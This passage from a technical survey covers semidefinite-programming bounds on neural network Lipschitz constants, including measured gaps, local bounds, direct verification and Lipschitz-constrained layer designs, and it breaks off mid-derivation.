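For these two networks, LipSDP-NSR is only 2.6% and 2.1% above the pattern bound, while the sampled lower bound is 4.7% and 8.2% below it, so most of the gap between LipSDP-NSR and the sampled bound comes from sampling. Pauli and colleagues trained four more networks of the same two sizes, two without adversarial examples and two with adversarial examples in which the change to each pixel was limited. Across all six networks, LipSDP-NSR exceeded the pattern bound by 1.0% to 3.4%.

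In networks with one hidden layer, the gap between the sampled value and LipSDP-NSR grows with width, reaching 28% for 128 units. Sampling probably accounts for much of this increase, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional pair while the number of samples stays the same.

#### Why depth makes the gap larger

Small losses at each layer would not explain the results for deep networks. If each of the 17 hidden layers in the 18-layer network loosened the bound by 3.4%, the total would be a factor of about 1.8, far below 65. The rest must come from patterns that no input produces, from losses that appear only when layers interact, or from sampling that misses the steepest regions. No published experiment separates these causes for deep networks.

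*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* describes a calculation that would be exact and shows where LipSDP departs from it. Start at the output and let $V_l(y, y') = \lVert y - y' \rVert_2^2$. Then go backward through the network, defining

$$V_{i-1}(u, u') = V_i\big(\ell_i(u), \ell_i(u')\big) ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes. At the input, $V_0(x, x')$ is the exact squared distance between the outputs, and the largest ratio of $V_0(x, x')$ to $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$ is the square of the Lipschitz constant. The calculation is intractable because each $V_i$ is a general function of two vectors. LipSDP replaces it with a quadratic function $\Delta^\top X_i \Delta$, which depends only on the difference between the two vectors and not on where they lie.

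The two-block residual network from earlier, with $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f(x) = y - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, shows the effect of this replacement. Its second block halves distances between positive values of $y$ and preserves distances between negative values, so the exact $V_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}(y - y')^2$ for positive values and $(y - y')^2$ for negative ones. To cover both cases, a quadratic function of the difference must be at least $(y - y')^2$ everywhere. The first block doubles distances only between positive values, for which this larger function is unnecessary. LipSDP combines the doubling with the larger function and gives a bound of 2 for a network whose true constant is 1. In a deep network, such a mismatch can occur at every layer, and the resulting factors multiply.

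The size of the gap also depends on training. For an 18-layer network with 128 units per layer, the ratio of LipSDP-NSR to the sampled value is 45 after adversarial training. For a network of the same shape that Pauli and colleagues trained in the usual way, LipSDP-NSR gives about 556,000 and sampling gives 150.6, a ratio of almost 3,700. The weight-norm product for that network is 8.73 million. With 32 units per layer, by contrast, the ratio is somewhat smaller after ordinary training, 50 instead of 65, so adversarial training does not always narrow the gap. (At least one number in these experiments is wrong. For a five-layer network with 64 units, the printed lower bound of 68.40 exceeds the upper bound of 64.06.)

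#### Why the rewritten form can do worse than the product

LipSDP-RR gives bounds 30% above the weight-norm product for the five-layer network and 38% above it for the eight-layer network. Its bounds are larger because each activation layer can loosen them by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$, which does not happen with the product.

The weights usually prevent the full possible stretch of 41% per hidden layer. LipSDP-RR exceeds LipSDP-NSR by a factor of 1.7 on the five-layer network, which has four hidden layers, and by a factor of 2.7 on the eight-layer network, which has seven. Both factors correspond to about 15% per hidden layer.

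Unlike the product, LipSDP-RR still partly accounts for how neighboring weight matrices align. With one hidden layer, this advantage can outweigh the loss. For 32 units, LipSDP-RR gives a bound of 40.28, while the product gives 42.46.

#### Results for changes per pixel

The gaps are larger in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The next table shows bounds for a single class score. Each converted bound is the Euclidean LipSDP-NSR bound multiplied by 28.

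| Network | Sampled lower bound | LipSDP-NSR | Converted bound | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 142.42 | 202.82 | 632.52 | 543 |
| 5 layers, 32 units | 932.89 | 2,969.5 | 6,286.8 | 522,712 |
| 8 layers, 32 units | 873.65 | 4,303.9 | 11,229 | $2.01 \times 10^7$ |
| 18 layers, 32 units | 1,693.49 | 175,990 | 488,100 | $2.23 \times 10^{13}$ |

The program designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives bounds two to three times tighter than those converted from Euclidean bounds. This may be partly because the Euclidean bounds cover all ten class scores and the $\ell_\infty$ bounds cover only one. The norm product is almost useless for deep networks, because at 18 layers it is more than 100 million times the LipSDP-NSR bound.

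LipSDP-NSR exceeds the pattern bound by 16% to 41% on the six small networks where that bound is known, compared with 1.0% to 3.4% in the Euclidean norm. This is consistent with the weaker guarantee from Grothendieck's inequality, but that guarantee applies to the complete sorting constraint, whereas Pauli and colleagues set $S = P = 0$.

Two results from Pauli and colleagues suggest that setting $S = P = 0$ loosened the $\ell_\infty$ bounds. For one hidden layer of 64 units, LipSDP-RR gives 870.8 and LipSDP-NSR gives 885.89. For 128 units, the values are 1,033.1 and 1,058.8. With the complete constraint, LipSDP-NSR could never give a looser bound than LipSDP-RR, because a LipSDP-RR certificate covers all responses of the two ReLUs, including those that MaxMin can produce, and restricting it to these gives a certificate for the complete constraint. Unless the solver was inaccurate, the simplification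 therefore raised both LipSDP-NSR bounds by about 2% or more, even though preliminary tests by Pauli and colleagues had found no loss.

### Measured gaps in residual networks

Pauli and colleagues also tested residual MaxMin networks on MNIST. The first and last layers are linear, and every layer between them is a residual block $x + \mathrm{MaxMin}(Wx + b)$. The norm product in the table multiplies the norms of the two linear layers by $1 + \lVert W_i \rVert_2$ for each block. LipSDP-NSR uses the complete program with $S = 0$, which does not loosen the bound for residual networks.

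| Network | Sampled lower bound | LipSDP-NSR | With $S = P = 0$ | Norm product | LipSDP-NSR / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 32 units | 15.33 | 29.75 (2 s) | 33.04 (1 s) | 55.64 | 1.9 |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 14.28 | 31.40 (21 s) | 34.64 (11 s) | 53.25 | 2.2 |
| 8 layers, 32 units | 8.99 | 21.34 (18 s) | 22.98 (7 s) | 46.60 | 2.4 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 8.34 | 17.88 (371 s) | 18.52 (115 s) | 35.76 | 2.1 |
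| 8 layers, 128 units | 7.82 | 17.68 (4,629 s) | 18.14 (2,112 s) | 34.90 | 2.3 |

The LipSDP-NSR bound is roughly twice the sampled value and about half the norm product. Setting $S = P = 0$ cuts the running time by half or more and raises the bound by 3% to 11%. For an unrolled residual network with 128 units per layer, the complete program took 77 minutes because its matrix has almost no zero blocks. The feed-forward program for the same depth and width took under four minutes.

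The eight-layer ratios are between 2.1 and 2.4 for the residual networks and between 2.8 and 3.5 for the feed-forward networks in the main experiment. This may not mean that LipSDP is tighter for residual networks, because the two experiments differ in several ways. The residual networks reached only 90% accuracy, compared with 96% for the feed-forward ones, and their sampled slopes are much smaller, at about 8 instead of more than 100. A network that fits the data less closely can be less steep, and its branches may add little to the skip connections. In that case even the norm product cannot be far above the true constant. For example, six blocks whose branches have norm 0.1 contribute a factor of at most $1.1^6 \approx 1.8$.

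The programs also cover different parts of the networks. For the residual networks, Pauli and colleagues analyzed only the blocks together and multiplied the result by the norms of the first and last layers. This probably made the residual bounds looser than a single program for the whole network would have, because multiplying the norms ignores how the directions in the linear layers line up with those in the blocks. Random sampling may also fall short of the steepest slope by different amounts in the two kinds of network. A fair comparison would need networks with similar accuracy and training, one program for each whole network, and tighter lower bounds.

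### ReLU and similar networks

Most recent papers on deep networks with slope-restricted activations report only upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. If we divide the weight-norm product by the LipSDP bound, we know that the product exceeds the true constant by at least this factor. The ratio does not show how far the LipSDP bound itself is above the true constant.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, this ratio is 1.9 for the MNIST network with one hidden layer. The product is 2.4 times the LipDiff bound for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and the 73% reduction for AlexNet corresponds to a ratio of 3.7. Only the MNIST network has a useful lower bound, which comes from the $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ guarantee.

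The ratios are larger for the deep residual networks in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*. The fully connected network has 18 layers and classifies 97.4% of MNIST test images correctly. Its norm product is 61 times the joint program's bound of 7,265. The convolutional network classifies 98.7% correctly, and its norm product is eight times the best bound.

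Even the better of these bounds certifies very little. If the top two scores differ by 10, a Lipschitz bound of 7,265 gives a certified radius of about 0.001. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing a single pixel by one step out of 255 moves the image by 0.004. Without a lower bound on the true constant, we can't tell whether this network is really so sensitive or whether most of the 7,265 is overestimate.

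## Bounds over a limited region of inputs

A global Lipschitz bound must account for the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from every input of interest. A robustness certificate for one image concerns only nearby inputs. A local Lipschitz bound applies only to pairs of inputs from a chosen region, usually a ball or a box around one input, and can be much smaller than the global bound. For example, the function $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has a global Lipschitz constant of 1, but its local constant between 2 and 3 is 0 because it is flat there.

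### Slope limits for each neuron

LipSDP can compute a Lipschitz bound over a region by first bounding each neuron's pre-activation there, then finding the activation's smallest and largest slopes on that range, and solving the program with these slopes in place of the global limits.

A ReLU's slope limits are both 1 if its pre-activation stays positive, both 0 if it stays negative, and still 0 and 1 if it can change sign. For tanh, any range that excludes zero narrows the limits. From 1 to 2, for example, they are about 0.070 and 0.420.

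The limits now differ between neurons, so we place them on the diagonals of two matrices, $A$ for the lower limits and $B$ for the upper ones. For one hidden layer, the inequality is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I - 2 W_1^\top A T B W_1 & W_1^\top (A + B) T \\ T (A + B) W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The earlier proof still works for any two inputs in the region. Both pre-activations of a neuron lie in its range, so the chord between them has a slope within the neuron's limits. The biases now affect the result because they shift the ranges.

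If a neuron's two limits are both equal to $s$, its constraint $(\Delta v - \alpha \Delta z)(\Delta v - \beta \Delta z) \le 0$ becomes

$$(\Delta v - s \Delta z)^2 \le 0 .$$

A square cannot be negative, so this is the equation $\Delta v = s \Delta z$, and the neuron is linear.

For $g$ on $[2, 3]$, the pre-activations lie in $[2, 3]$ and $[1, 2]$, so both slopes are 1. Let the input change by $\delta$ and the activations by $p$ and $q$. With $T = I$, the quadratic form is

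$$(p - q)^2 - \rho \delta^2 - 2(p - \delta)^2 - 2(q - \delta)^2 = -\rho \delta^2 - (p + q - 2\delta)^2 .$$

It is never positive, even for $\rho = 0$, so the program certifies the exact local constant of 0.

Narrower limits also help with smooth activations, whose neurons never become exactly linear. The tanh network from the earlier counterexample, $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5$, has a global bound of 1. Between $x = 3$ and $x = 4$, both neurons are on nearly flat parts of the curve, and the local bound is 0.0705, close to the true local constant of 0.0693.

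Restricting the inputs to a region tightens the bound only if it narrows the slope limits. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the global bound is 2, although the Lipschitz constant is 1. The local program gives the exact value on $[1, 2]$, where neither neuron switches, but on $[-1, 1]$ both neurons switch and the bound is 2 again.

### Finding the ranges

Finding the exact range of every pre-activation in a deep network takes too much computation, so Hashemi and colleagues enclose each range in an interval. Their input region is a box, and the first layer's intervals follow directly from the weights and the width of the box. For later layers, they bound each activation curve with one straight line above it and one below. For example, ReLU lies below the line $0.75(z + 1)$ on the range from $-1$ to 3. To find the largest possible pre-activation in the next layer, they use the upper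 lines for positive weights and the lower lines for negative ones, then maximize the resulting linear function over the previous layer's intervals.

These intervals are valid but often too wide, because the calculation lets the neurons of the previous layer take their extreme values independently. The excess width can grow with depth, leaving fewer neurons with narrow slope limits.

Once the ranges are known, Hashemi and colleagues solve one program for the whole network. On random tanh networks, the ratio of the local bound to the global one approached 1 as they enlarged the box. On a random ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their bounds were tighter than those of Fast-Lip and of a linear-programming relaxation of LipMIP.

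### Computing ranges and bounds together

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, by Xu and Sivaranjani, combines the two calculations. It works through the network in the same way as ECLipsE, passing one matrix $X_{i-1}$ from layer to layer, and its region is a ball of radius $r$. At layer $i$ it performs these steps:

1. It computes a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each pre-activation $j$ of the layer, $\ell_j = \sqrt{(W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top)_{jj}}$.
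2. It evaluates the network at the center of the ball. If $c_j$ is the pre-activation there, the range over the ball is at most $c_j \pm r \ell_j$.
3. It reads off the slope limits and uses them to choose the layer's multipliers and the next matrix.

The first step uses the certificate for chosen inputs and outputs, keeping only row $j$ of $W_i$. The same method can bound how strongly one controller command depends on one sensor while the other sensors stay fixed, by keeping only that sensor's column of $W_1$ and that command's row of $W_l$.

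A larger multiplier on a linear neuron never worsens the bound, so the solver may return enormous values that cause rounding errors. To avoid this, Xu and Sivaranjani first solve for the multipliers of the other neurons, then give each linear neuron 100 times the average of those multipliers. If a whole layer is linear, they merge it with the next one. For $g$ on $[2, 3]$, merging gives $W_2 W_1 = 0$ without a semidefinite program.

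The method has three variants. Acc uses one multiplier per neuron, Fast uses one per layer, and CF replaces the small semidefinite programs with closed formulas. To make these formulas possible, CF sets every positive lower slope limit to 0, so it treats a ReLU that is always on as one that may switch.

#### Reported bounds and times

Xu and Sivaranjani used a laptop to test random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs over a ball of radius 1. The table covers the networks with 40 neurons per layer.

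| Layers | Weight-norm product | LipSDP-Neuron, global | ECLipsE, global | Acc, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.28 | 3.766 (7 s) | 4.941 (5 s) | 4.572 (7 s) |
| 10 | 81.68 | 1.950 (7 s) | 3.559 (10 s) | 2.069 (14 s) |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.911 (21 s) | 9.166 (17 s) | 6.211 (25 s) |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.193 (51 s) | 10.572 (23 s) | 0.170 (32 s) |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.113 (98 s) | 8.977 (29 s) | 1.322 (44 s) |

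The local bound is looser than the global LipSDP-Neuron bound for 11 of the 20 networks in this experiment, including the first three. Acc fixes the multipliers one layer at a time, and the resulting loss can outweigh the gain from restricting the inputs to a region. This is consistent with Xu and Sivaranjani's proof that narrower slope limits never loosen the bound, because that proof concerns the optimum of the joint program. A global bound is also valid locally, so users can compute both and keep the smaller one.

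These tests do not include the local program of Hashemi and colleagues. With the same slope limits, its optimum would be at least as tight as the Acc bound, so the tests do not measure how much the layer-by-layer shortcut loosens the bound.

For 20 larger random networks, with 30 to 70 layers and ELU activations, 12 of the Acc bounds are below 0.01 and the other eight are between 55 and about 37,000. For 60 layers of 120 neurons, Acc gives $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ in 15 minutes, while LipSDP-Neuron, split into pieces of ten layers, gives a global bound of 360 in 23 minutes. For 60 layers of 60 neurons, Acc gives 55, looser than the 25 from split LipSDP.

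This is partly because the method uses the bound on earlier layers to compute the ranges in the next layer. A tight bound gives narrow ranges, which narrow the slope limits and tighten the following bound. Wide ranges have the opposite effect. Small differences in the early layers can therefore grow into differences of many orders of magnitude.

The radius of the ball has a similar effect. The next table is for a five-layer leaky ReLU network whose weight norms have a product of 66.975. The norm of its Jacobian at the center of the ball is 0.235, which is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant for every radius.

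| Radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.206 | 13.798 | 23.028 |
| 1 | 9.175 | 12.465 | 20.702 |
| 1/5 | 1.612 | 6.855 | 15.210 |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.290 | 11.510 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.875 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.294 |

At the smallest radius in the table, Acc and Fast match the lower bound to three decimals. This is expected when no neuron switches within the ball, because the network is then linear there and its local Lipschitz constant equals the norm of its Jacobian. CF stays far above this value because it discards the lower slope limits. In a 30-layer network, the Acc bound falls from about 85,000 to 0.009 when the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25.

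### From a local bound to a robustness radius

A local bound says nothing about inputs outside its region. If $L(r)$ is a bound for the ball of radius $r$ around an input, the certified radius is therefore

$$\min\left( r, \; \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\, L(r)} \right) .$$

The certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius $r$, but enlarging the ball to raise this limit also raises $L(r)$. The best $r$ is usually where the two terms are equal.

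Suppose a classifier chooses class A when $g(x) > 1/2$, and take the input $x = 2.5$, where $g = 1$. The global constant of 1 certifies a radius of 0.5, without the factor $\sqrt{2}$ because there is only one score. The local constant is 0 on every interval around 2.5 up to $[1, 4]$, which certifies a radius of 1.5. On any larger interval the constant is 1, so the certified radius is again 0.5. The decision changes at $x = 0.5$, which is 2 away from the input.

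Hashemi and colleagues searched for the best region for one MNIST image, using a ReLU network with three hidden layers. They measured the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel. The local bound of 6.75 certified changes of up to 0.0589 per pixel, compared with 0.0277 for the global bound of 14.38. Xu and Sivaranjani, also using an MNIST network, report certified radii that are on average 6.14 times larger than those from the weight-norm product. A global LipSDP bound would also provide part of that improvement.

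Local certificates in control have the same limitation, because a trajectory might leave the region. Hashemi and colleagues studied a network controlling a system with two state variables, each ranging from $-5$ to 5, but could prove stability only over a box from $-0.669$ to 0.669. Inside this box they found an ellipse that no trajectory leaves, so the local certificate remains valid along any trajectory that starts in the ellipse.

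### Testing whether a local bound is exact

The Lipschitz constant over a region depends on every pair of inputs in it, but certifying robustness only requires comparing each input with the original one. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the largest distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x_0)$ over all $x$ in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a fixed input $x_0$. They call this largest distance the local Lipschitz constant, although it is not a ratio. If it is less than the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the decision cannot change within the ball.

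In the example with $g$, the largest change from $g(2.5)$ within a distance of 1.9 is 0.4. This is less than the 0.5 needed to change the decision, so an exact calculation certifies a radius of 1.9. It also certifies any other radius below 2.

Because $x_0$ is fixed, the program can describe each activation itself instead of its change. For a pre-activation $z$, the output $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the only number that satisfies

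$$v \ge 0, \qquad v - z \ge 0, \qquad v(v - z) = 0 .$$

Products of nonnegative numbers are nonnegative, so $v_i v_j \ge 0$ and $v_i (v_j - z_j) \ge 0$ hold for any two neurons $i$ and $j$. Ebihara and colleagues give each inequality its own multiplier and prove that these multipliers include the couplings from LipSDP-Network. The couplings are valid here because each constraint concerns a single input.

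One can test whether the bound is exact by solving the dual program, whose unknown is a matrix $H$. If the optimal $H$ satisfies a condition on its rank, the bound is exact and the worst input can be recovered from $H$. In the simplest case, $H$ has rank one, so $H = hh^\top$ with $h = (1, x, v)$. The dual constraints then ensure that $x$ lies in the ball and $v$ contains the network's actual activations at $x$, so the bound equals the output distance at a real input. If the rank condition fails, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

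The method covers networks with one hidden layer. The program is too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first construct a smaller network that has the same outputs near $x_0$.

Bound propagation avoids semidefinite programs. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2022) use it to derive local $\ell_\infty$ bounds and can combine it with splitting the region into smaller parts.

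### Verifying an input directly

One can also skip the Lipschitz constant and directly bound the gap between the correct class's score and another class's over the ball. If the gap stays positive for every other class, the decision cannot change. Bound propagation bounds the gap by finding a linear function that lies below it everywhere in the ball.

Standard methods of this kind first enclose a Euclidean ball in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the box's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a semidefinite relaxation to fit the linear function directly to the ball. The relaxation has a closed-form solution with only one extra parameter per layer.

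For example, suppose we bound $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ from below on the disc of radius 1 with the linear function $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + h$. The linear function is a valid lower bound on the enclosing square only if $h \leq -1$, but on the disc $h = -1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.707$ is low enough. Using this larger $h$ raises the lower bound over the disc from $-1.707$ to $-1.414$, which is the true minimum.

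Chiu and colleagues compared the methods on 200 images per network. The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified. The attack column gives the percentage that withstood a gradient-based attack, and no valid method can verify a higher percentage. α-CROWN is the bound-propagation method that SDP-CROWN extends.

| Network | Radius | Attack | Weight-norm product | LipSDP, global | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
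|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 29 | 30.5 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5 | 39 | 39 | 7.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 | No result | 2.5 | 63.5 |

SDP-CROWN verified more images than either Lipschitz method on every network, even though Chiu and colleagues had favored the Lipschitz methods by training the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds. SDP-CROWN is not always the tightest direct method. On the fully connected MNIST network, a full semidefinite relaxation verified 53% of the images, almost as many as withstood the attack, but took about 0.3 hours per image.

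A global Lipschitz bound is computed only once for all images. For CNN-A, LipSDP took 1.7 hours in total, while SDP-CROWN took 12 seconds per image, or about 33 hours for 10,000 images. A local Lipschitz bound must be computed separately for each image because each image needs its own region. Chiu and colleagues did not test local Lipschitz bounds.

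## Training and building networks with the inequality

LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network whose weights are already fixed. For deep networks trained in the usual way, this bound is often too large to certify much. Using the matrix inequality before the weights are fixed can produce a network with a small bound. Some researchers add the inequality to the training problem as a penalty or constraint. Others solve it by hand to derive formulas for layers that satisfy it for any parameter values.

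### The inequality as a constraint on the weights

When the weights are unknown too, entries such as $T W_1$ in the LipSDP matrix are products of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. A single neuron shows the difficulty. For $f(x) = w_2 \, \varphi(w_1 x)$ with slopes between 0 and 1, the inequality with $\rho = 1$ and multiplier $t$ is equivalent to

$$t \, w_1^2 + \frac{w_2^2}{t} \le 2 .$$

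If $t$ is free, this allows all weights with $|w_1 w_2| \le 1$. That set is not convex, since it contains $(4, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 4)$ but not their midpoint. For a fixed $t$, the permitted weights form an ellipse, which is convex but covers only part of the set. With $t = 1$, the ellipse is a disc that excludes $(2, \tfrac12)$.

Pauli and colleagues accept this restriction: as described earlier, they fix $T$ and set $\alpha = 0$. Giving the output its own row and column then makes the inequality linear in $\rho$ and the weights. For one hidden layer it is

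$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & \beta W_1^\top T & 0 \\ \beta T W_1 & -2T & W_2^\top \\ 0 & W_2 & -I \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The training loss is not convex, so a semidefinite solver cannot minimize it. Pauli and colleagues therefore keep two copies of the weights and alternate between them, using a standard scheme called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM):

1. Gradient descent updates the first copy to reduce the training loss, with an extra term that pulls it toward the second copy.
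2. A semidefinite program updates $\rho$ and the second copy. It minimizes a multiple of $\rho$ plus a term that pulls the second copy toward the first, subject to the matrix inequality.
3. A set of correction terms accumulates the remaining difference between the copies, which pushes them together in later rounds.

In another version, the user chooses $\rho$ in advance, and the semidefinite program only has to keep the second copy within that bound. The guarantee then holds after every round, but only for the second copy. Neither version comes with a proof that the alternation converges.

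How much fixing $T$ restricts a network depends on the activation. ReLU networks can in principle still represent all the same functions, because rescaling the neurons can turn any positive $T$ into any other without changing the function. This rescaling does not work for tanh, which Pauli and colleagues used in their experiments. For example, $\tfrac12 \tanh(2x)$ has a maximum slope of 1, but a one-neuron network with $t = 1$ and $\rho = 1$ cannot represent it. To limit the restriction, they suggest first training a network normally, then running LipSDP on it and fixing $T$ at the resulting value.

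The table shows their results for networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. L2 regularization penalizes the squares of the weights.

| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| L2 regularization | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| LipSDP penalty | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The LipSDP penalty reduced the bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took 45 times as long. During training, the semidefinite program has about 10,000 unknown weights, compared with 51 unknowns when certifying the finished network. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, put the practical limit of such constrained training at around 1,000 neurons.

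Training can also use a bound that is easy to differentiate. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* adds a term to the loss that rewards large certified radii around correctly classified examples. It computes these radii from LipLT bounds on the score gaps and replaces the minimum over the other classes with a smooth lower bound that approximates it.

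#### The 2025 variants

ul Abdeen and colleagues no longer need to fix $T$. Their method, Lip-Loop, applies the loop transformation described earlier and then introduces new unknowns for $T^{-1}$ and for its products with the transformed weights. The inequality is linear in these unknowns. The products reappear in an equation that links the new unknowns to the network's actual weights, so the training problem as a whole is still not convex. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the method with fixed $T$. Each round still requires a semidefinite program for the whole network.

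For larger networks they propose RS-LMI, which replaces this program with one penalty per weight matrix, based on the condition

$$W_i^\top W_i \preceq \tau_i I .$$

The smallest possible $\tau_i$ is the squared spectral norm of $W_i$, so the resulting certificate is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. Although ul Abdeen and colleagues present this as a way of splitting LipSDP, the split loses what makes LipSDP tighter than this product.

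RS-LMI saves more time by testing the condition only on a random low-dimensional subspace. The certificate is claimed to hold with high probability, but the subspace can easily miss the direction that $W_i$ stretches most. If a layer with 1,000 inputs responds to only one direction, the largest stretch within a random 50-dimensional subspace is typically about 0.22 times the true norm. A safe certificate would use the norms of the final weights.

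The reported bound for a CIFAR-10 network with 83% accuracy is 13.58. LipDiff gives a slightly higher bound, 14.82, for a different network with the same types of layers. The reported bound for ResNet-18, a residual network trained on ImageNet, is 65,464, which is too large for a useful certificate.

### Residual layers with a bound of 1

Araujo and colleagues avoid solving a semidefinite program during training by finding weights that always satisfy the inequality. They start from the single-block inequality described earlier, here for the residual layer $x + G\varphi(W^\top x + b)$ with slopes between 0 and 1. Setting $\rho = 1$ makes its top left block zero, so the off-diagonal blocks must also be zero, which means $G = -WT$. The remaining condition is $T W^\top W T \preceq 2T$. For positive $T$, we can write $R = 2T^{-1}$, a diagonal matrix that the original paper calls $T$, and the layer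 becomes

$$h(x) = x - 2 W R^{-1} \varphi(W^\top x + b) \qquad \text{with} \qquad W^\top W \preceq R .$$

A direct calculation confirms that this layer never increases distances. Let $\Delta z = W^\top \Delta x$ be the change in the pre-activations and $\Delta v$ the change in the activations. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \lVert \Delta x - 2WR^{-1}\Delta v \rVert_2^2 &= \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 - 4 \, \Delta z^\top R^{-1} \Delta v + 4 \, \Delta v^\top R^{-1} W^\top W R^{-1} \Delta v \\ &\le \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 - 4 \sum_j \frac{\Delta v_j (\Delta z_j - \Delta v_j)}{R_{jj}} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 . \end{aligned}$$

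The first inequality uses $W^\top W \preceq R$, and the second uses the slope limits, which make every term of the sum nonnegative.

The second step fails for activations without these slope limits. With $W = R = 1$ and no bias, ReLU gives $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but the absolute value gives $x - 2|x|$, which has slope 3 for negative $x$. When MaxMin swaps its two inputs, the layer $x - 2\,\mathrm{MaxMin}(x)$ also stretches their difference by a factor of 3. GELU and SiLU are excluded too, because subtracting the branch where their slope is negative makes the layer steeper than the skip connection alone.

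#### Choosing the diagonal matrix

The simplest choice, $R = \lVert W \rVert_2^2 \, I$, gives the convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues had derived in 2022 from a differential equation. But the largest singular value then determines the scale of every neuron. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ without biases, the second coordinate of the layer is only $x_2 - \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whereas $R = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ gives $x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with the same Lipschitz bound of 1.

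Gershgorin's theorem provides a choice that treats neurons separately without requiring a spectral norm:

$$R_{ii} = \sum_j |W^\top W|_{ij} \, \frac{q_j}{q_i} .$$

The positive numbers $q_i$ are extra learned parameters. Araujo and colleagues call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). Gradient descent can train $W$, $b$ and the $q_i$ freely, because the formula ensures $W^\top W \preceq R$ whatever their values.

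The same matrices $R$ also give linear layers $W R^{-1/2} x + b$ with a Lipschitz bound of 1. Setting $R = \lVert W \rVert_2^2 \, I$ gives spectral normalization, which divides a weight matrix by its norm, and setting all $q_i = 1$ gives almost-orthogonal layers (AOL). The proof for linear layers does not involve the activation, so these layers can be combined with GroupSort or any other activation that never increases distances. The network's certified Lipschitz bound is then just the product of the layer bounds.

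In an October 2023 erratum, Araujo and colleagues wrote that an implementation issue had made the certified accuracies in their original paper inaccurate.

Layers with a bound of 1 can also make a deep network too flat, since each layer's true Lipschitz constant may be below 1. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* therefore gives a version of the layer with an adjustable bound $\sqrt{\rho}$. This version multiplies the skip connection by $\sqrt{\rho}$, divides the branch by $\sqrt{\rho}$, and relaxes the condition to $W^\top W \preceq \rho R$.

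### The sandwich layer

Araujo and colleagues handle each residual layer separately. Wang and Manchester instead found a formula for feed-forward networks that covers the LipSDP inequality for all layers together. Its building block is the sandwich layer,

$$h \mapsto \sqrt{2} \, A^\top \Psi \, \varphi\big(\sqrt{2} \, \Psi^{-1} B h + b\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix. The activation sits between two matrices that share a limited budget, so increasing $B$ in some direction leaves less room for $A$. A formula called the Cayley transform produces suitable matrices $A$ and $B$ from unconstrained parameters, at the cost of a matrix inversion.

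To see that the layer's bound is 1, let $\Delta h$ be the change in the input and $\Delta v$ the change in the activations, and set $u = B^\top \Psi \Delta v$. The squared length of the output change is

$$2 \, \lVert A^\top \Psi \Delta v \rVert_2^2 = 2 \, \lVert \Psi \Delta v \rVert_2^2 - 2 \, \lVert u \rVert_2^2 .$$

Adding up the slope constraints with the multiplier $T = \Psi^2$ gives $\lVert \Psi \Delta v \rVert_2^2 \le \sqrt{2} \, u^\top \Delta h$. The squared length is therefore at most

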